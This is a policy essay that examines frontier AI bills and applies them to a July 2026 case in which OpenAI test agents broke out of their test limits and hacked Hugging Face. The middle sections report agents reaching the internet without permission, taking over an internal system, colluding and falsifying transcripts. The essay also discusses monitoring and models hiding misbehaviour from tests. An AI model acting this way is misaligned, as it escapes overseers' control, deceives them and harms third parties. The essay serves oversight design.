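To be covered by SB 1047, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. Its developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an auditor every year. The bill barred release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules, but developers wouldn't have needed a license.

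In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialized models might become just as dangerous, and that the bill didn't account for whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

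Newsom's objection would be wrong if dangerous abilities always appeared first in the largest models and never spread to smaller ones. He was partly right, because although the agents that caused the worst incidents of 2026 came from leading developers, more efficient training will let smaller companies match today's models later. But SB 53 has the same weakness, because it also applies mainly to the largest developers. When Newsom announced his signature in 2025, he said the state could protect communities while its AI industry thrived, and that the new law "strikes that balance".

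Concern about the size threshold therefore can't explain both decisions. The duties changed much more than the coverage did. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. "Balance" is the better explanation, since he accepted a similar threshold once the burden was lighter.

Other things also changed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. An expert group he set up at the time of the veto supported transparency and incident reporting in its June 2025 report. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while many developers had opposed SB 1047. Congress had also just declined to block state AI laws. Any of these changes could have influenced Newsom, and two decisions are too few to tell which did.

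### How positions changed

Several members of Congress, and the president, have also moved since they first took a position:

| | Earlier position | Position in 2026 | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | A license for advanced models (2023) | Mandatory testing before deployment | The licensing framework never became a bill |
| Obernolte | Regulation by sector (2024) | An under secretary for AI security, with audits of large developers | California and New York passed frontier laws |
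| Cruz | "Light" federal rules and a ten-year bar on state AI laws (2025) | Talks on a duty of care for developers, while still overriding state laws | The 99 to 1 vote and the Hugging Face attack |
| Sanders | A moratorium on data centers (early 2026) | A permanent ban on superintelligence as well | The Hugging Face attack |
| Trump | Removing federal restrictions (2025) | Voluntary reviews and a voluntary accord | More capable models and public warnings from their developers |

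Cruz moved the furthest. In 2025 he introduced a bill that would have let companies seek decade-long waivers from federal regulations, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*. A year later he was negotiating a draft that would have let the government block an unsafe model. As Stan notes, that draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so Cruz had changed his mind about federal duties but not state ones.

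Obernolte released his draft in early June, the same week Trump ordered voluntary reviews, so neither man was reacting to the July attack. Cruz's talks and Sanders's second bill came after the attack, so it may have changed their minds, but the timing doesn't prove that.

Warner told AP in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Events after the attack only partly support his claim. Members proposed stronger bills than before, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

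### Polls and ballot measures

Politicians may also take a position because voters like it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported widespread unease two weeks before the midterms. But poll results depend heavily on what pollsters ask.

In a CNBC poll reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. Both options presupposed that Congress was working on regulations, so the 55% weren't choosing to leave companies unregulated, and the comparison doesn't show how many would support a license. Only 29% of the same group would support a data center within ten miles of their homes, so many people who oppose a pause also don't want a data center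 nearby.

The exit polls have a similar limitation, because a voter worried about electricity bills and a voter worried about superintelligence could have given the same answers in either NBC's poll or CBS's. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their community.

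An August survey asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centers in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 28% raised the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A candidate who promises to stop data centers is therefore mainly appealing to local concerns.

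The same article reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centers. But more than half of the successful measures, 21, were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The institute generally opposes such regulation, but its point about the count is fair. None of the 40 approved measures licensed or paused the training of a model.

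Public opinion plausibly explains some of the changes. Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a Washington Post study which found that candidates' posts about data centers went from mostly positive to significantly negative between 2024 and 2026. Republicans were more negative than Democrats. But Trump kept promoting data centers before an election in which they were unpopular, so polls don't explain his position. The campaign and the Hugging Face attack came in the same months, so their effects on Sanders are hard to separate.

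### Campaign money and lobbying

AI companies and investors have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in funding commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

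This spending shows which candidates the donors preferred, but not that the money changed anyone's position, because donors usually choose politicians who already agree with them. A large campaign against one candidate could also frighten politicians who were never targeted, and spending records would barely show that effect. The evidence that money changes positions would be stronger if lawmakers changed theirs after receiving it while similar lawmakers who received none did not.

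Lobbying by AI companies does not easily explain what Congress has done. Companies lobbied for a federal law that would displace state ones, yet the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the 2025 version and no later version has passed. The industry's wishes have also changed. By June 2026 Altman was promoting OpenAI's proposal for mandatory review of models, a year after he spoke against requiring government approval. Review is weaker than approval, but a lawmaker who held the same position throughout could have disagreed with OpenAI in 2025 and agreed with it in 2026.

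Semafor reported that Hawley and other Republican populists were reluctant to give AI firms anything resembling a win. Industry support could therefore make a bill less attractive to them.

### Committee power

Committee jurisdiction is another possible explanation, especially for Cruz. The day after he blocked Warner's bill, he blocked one from his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Party loyalty can't explain that objection, but he may have been protecting his committee, since a chair can have little influence over the text of a bill that passes by unanimous consent.

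The Take It Down Act also fits this explanation. Cruz was willing to pass that bill by unanimous consent in 2024, but it was his own, and his committee had already approved it. His stated belief in an open process would also explain this. A better test would be a bill that another committee had thoroughly examined. If Cruz still objected because it hadn't gone through Commerce, jurisdiction would look like the stronger reason.

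Committee jurisdiction explains less of what Hawley and Blumenthal have done. They led a Judiciary subcommittee, but the testing bill they introduced in 2025 went to Cruz's Commerce Committee, where it has stayed. If they had cared mainly about their own committee's influence, they would probably have written a bill that Judiciary could control, such as one on liability. Hawley has also sponsored bills of that kind, so his interest in AI isn't confined to either committee.

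## One incident under each kind of law, and how the options combine

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No federal law on frontier models existed at the time, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part. Applying each proposal to this incident suggests which of them would have covered the models, and how early.

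### What happened and who knew

Two OpenAI models took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main one was a research model that only OpenAI's staff used. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers but ran in these tests with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI first described the more capable model as "pre-release" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In August it said it had never intended to release that model. This matters because a law on releases would eventually cover a pre-release model but might never cover a research model.

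| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at around this time |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents misusing an internal system during a hacking test | Staff on call, who advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over that system | Security staff, who made repairs before tests resumed on 7 July |
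| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public |

OpenAI therefore learned of its role nine days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The earlier warnings became public only on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report.

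Most of these dates come from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to work alone, and about 700 had joined the attack. Its three investigators spent six days at the company and were unpaid apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove non-public information from their report. They also didn't check OpenAI's own report, so they can't confirm what staff knew in May or when the company discovered the attack.

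### Seven laws applied to the attack

The next table assumes that each law had been fully in force since 1 January 2026, with its offices staffed and its tests ready. The license rows follow the designs in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the last three rows follow the FRONTIER Act. Every answer is an inference from the text of a bill or design, not a prediction of what OpenAI or officials would have done.

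| Would it have applied? | Before the attack | During the attack | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for release | Not to the research model | Not to the research model | Only to sales of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| License for training | Yes, if the model was above the threshold | Yes, through the license's conditions | Yes, the regulator could revoke the license |
| Data-center moratorium (S. 4214) | No, existing sites could keep running | No | No |
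| Pause on advanced development (Sanders-Casar) | Yes, it would have barred the training | Unclear for tests of finished models | Yes, for further training |
| Incident reporting | Possibly, by 30 June | No, OpenAI didn't yet know | Yes, by about 23 July |
| Audits | Yes, including internal use | Only if the assessor learned of the attack | Yes, officials could order an extra assessment |
| Emergency order | Only if officials knew and expected a catastrophe | No, officials didn't know | Possibly, but OpenAI was already shutting the model down |

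The biggest gap is in laws that apply only once a model is released. OpenAI could have kept training and testing its research model for years without applying for a release license. Senator Warner's access rule has the same gap, because it also depends on a release.

GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed a release license, but the license might not have helped. After the attack, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and controls could make it over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the same kind of test. A regulator that tested only the version on sale could have approved a model that was much more dangerous when its developer removed those controls.

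Licensing could add to the danger, because a regulator judging a model's hacking ability would want it tested with the safeguards off, as OpenAI was doing in July. A licensing law should therefore set rules for these tests.

A license for training could do this, since it would apply before testing began. OpenAI has said only that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders can't confirm that it exceeded 10^26 operations. If it did, the most useful license condition would have been continuous monitoring. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company already ran monitors on much of its other work, but not on these tests.

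An assessor could have noticed that omission, because the six-monthly assessments of very large developers in the U.S. Congress text of the FRONTIER Act cover internal use as well as released models. OpenAI could still have passed the yearly audit if its own plan hadn't promised to monitor hacking tests.

### When the report would have been due

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline would have depended on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. If the term covers an agent that gets outside the limits of a test, OpenAI knew enough on 27 June and would have had to report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. On a narrower reading, the deadline would have fallen on about 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public.

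Even the early report might not have prevented the attack. Officials could have ordered an extra assessment, but assessors would have struggled to finish it in 11 days. Nobody yet knew that the agents would attack Hugging Face, so officials couldn't have warned the company.

The bill also requires a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI would probably have discovered this only during its investigation, too late for an early warning.

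California's SB 53 was already in force in July, but it covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack probably didn't qualify. Congress should instead require reports whenever a model goes beyond the limits of a test or gains unauthorized access to a computer, even if it does no damage.

An emergency order would have faced a similar difficulty. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill's strongest powers apply only when there is a catastrophic risk. In late June the commerce secretary would have had evidence that agents had misused one company's internal software, which was serious but far from proof of an imminent catastrophe.

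### What the two halts would have stopped

Of these laws, the Sanders-Casar pause would most clearly have prevented OpenAI from training the research model in May. It would also have stopped every other developer above its threshold, including any that had contained their models properly. It might have barred tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which already existed, depending on what counts as "development".

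GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated part of the attack and copied some private data, but nobody knows whether they would have broken into Hugging Face without the research model. In OpenAI's later test, that model often targeted systems outside its task, which is a reason to doubt that pausing new development would have removed the danger.

S. 4214 would have done almost nothing, because OpenAI could have kept using the computers it already had. If Congress had imposed such a halt several years earlier, OpenAI might not have had enough computing power to train these models so soon.

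### One way to combine the options

Congress could combine these options by requiring reports and audits immediately, adding a license requirement once the regulator has reliable tests, and using a short development pause when something goes wrong.

Reporting could begin 30 days after enactment, since a developer can describe an incident without detailed rules. Auditors would examine internal tests as well as products. After a serious incident, independent investigators would get the access that METR has requested. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The company shouldn't be able to limit which months the investigators examine.

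The license would apply to any model that could break into well-defended computer systems without human help. A developer would need a license before releasing the model or letting it work unsupervised inside the company. The regulator would have a year to publish its tests, and the requirement would start six months later. Before testing for this ability, a developer would have to show that its test environment was secure and that monitors were running.

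The pause would have two stages:

| | Automatic stop | Ordered pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model gets outside the limits of a test or training task, and staff can't rule this out within 30 minutes of an alert | A model enters another organization's computers without permission, or gets out again after a repair |
| Decision-maker | The developer or an outside evaluator working there | The under secretary for AI security, in writing |
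| What stops | The training or test runs involved | Training and unsupervised use of that model and any built from it |
| Time limit | Seven days, or less if the regulator accepts the repair | 30 days, renewable with new evidence up to 180 days, after which only Congress can extend it |
| Appeal | To the under secretary, who must answer within two days | To a federal judge, who must rule within five working days while the pause continues |

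During an ordered pause, the developer could still repair the model and test its containment. The order would have to state what the developer must do to end the pause, a requirement borrowed from the FRONTIER Act. Before restarting, the developer would have to turn on monitoring and let outside testers try to break out of the repaired environment.

Each order would cover one developer and need its own evidence. Orders could still halt much of the industry, because Anthropic had similar incidents in 2026 and, as MeriTalk reports, a Meta model hacked another company after a faulty test setting gave it internet access.

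### Testing the design on a false alarm

Suppose a technician accidentally leaves an internet connection open, and an agent uses it to read a programming manual. The agent has gone outside the limits of its test, so the developer stops the run, reports what happened, and closes the connection. The regulator accepts the repair two days later. The mistake delays one run by two days, or by a week if the regulator never replies.

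The under secretary could make a worse mistake by ordering a pause on the seventh day without good evidence. A judge would have to rule within five working days, so the developer would lose about two weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same developer might wait 45 days to get to court.

False alarms could also be frequent. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests. If one agent in 10,000 set off an alert by mistake, 30,000 agents would produce three false alerts. The automatic stop therefore covers only the runs involved, and staff have half an hour to check the alert.

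Some wrongful pauses would be acceptable if the justified ones prevented enough harm. Suppose a 30-day pause at one developer costs the public $5 billion, and nine out of ten such pauses prove unnecessary. Ten pauses would cost $50 billion, so to break even, the one justified pause would have to cut the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, like those in the earlier break-even example.

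### Testing the design on a missed danger

The July attack is a good test of whether the design would miss a real danger. The automatic stop should have begun in late May, when an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about all the earlier activity or understand its significance. If the team had treated the May breach as an ordinary software fault, the law wouldn't have stopped anything. An outside evaluator with access to the same alerts would have provided a second chance to notice the danger.

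The duty would have been harder to overlook on 27 June, because staff had already linked the activity to a hacking test. They would have had to stop the test two weeks before the break-in, instead of advising that it could continue.

The stop alone might not have been enough. OpenAI made repairs on 5 and 6 July and resumed its tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. A regulator that accepted the repairs without checking them would have made the same mistake. Outside testers might have found the remaining flaw, though they could have missed it too.

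If the agents had still escaped on 8 July, monitoring would have been the last protection. OpenAI estimated that staff would have had more than a day to stop them before the break-in. That is probably too little time for an official to collect evidence and write an order, so the automatic stop would have mattered more than the ordered pause.

The design would do much worse against a model that hid what it was doing, since that model might set off no alert and could also pass the licensing tests. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that today's misaligned models are "loud", because they cheat without hiding it well, but that different training could change this. Legislators who consider this likely should also cap the increase in computing power from one model to the next, since the cap would apply even if nobody had detected a problem.

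The pause would also miss a model that stayed inside its test environment but could teach someone to make a biological weapon. Congress would need to add that ability to the license, along with a test for it.

### When to choose a different mix

Legislators who agree about the July attack could still disagree about how much each measure would reduce risk. In the earlier table, a 45-day review breaks even if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.14 percentage points, and a six-month pause breaks even at 0.55. A legislator who expects a cut of 0.3 points from the review and 0.4 from the pause should support licensing and oppose a general pause. One who expects the review to barely reduce the risk should drop the license and keep the reports, audits and automatic stop.

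The value they place on avoiding extinction can reverse that choice. If they value every American life at the figure used earlier, even a very small cut in the risk would justify a six-month pause. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks safety researchers would use the time well should support pausing every leading developer before an incident occurs, unless they expect AI to save millions of lives soon.

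Estimates about China matter most for long pauses. Legislators who expect Chinese developers to catch up within months should put more weight on securing models against theft. Those who think Chinese developers mainly copy American models can accept a longer pause.

Legislators who fear political abuse could let only a judge renew a pause, though a dangerous model might restart if the pause expires before the court rules. If legislators distrust the companies more than the officials, they could drop the seven-day limit and keep the automatic stop in place until the regulator has inspected the repair. A small regulator could then delay harmless work for months.

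A legislator mainly concerned about electricity bills or local water supplies might still prefer a data-center moratorium. Its failure to prevent the July attack would be a poor reason to reject it for those purposes, but the legislator would need another law to deal with dangerous models.
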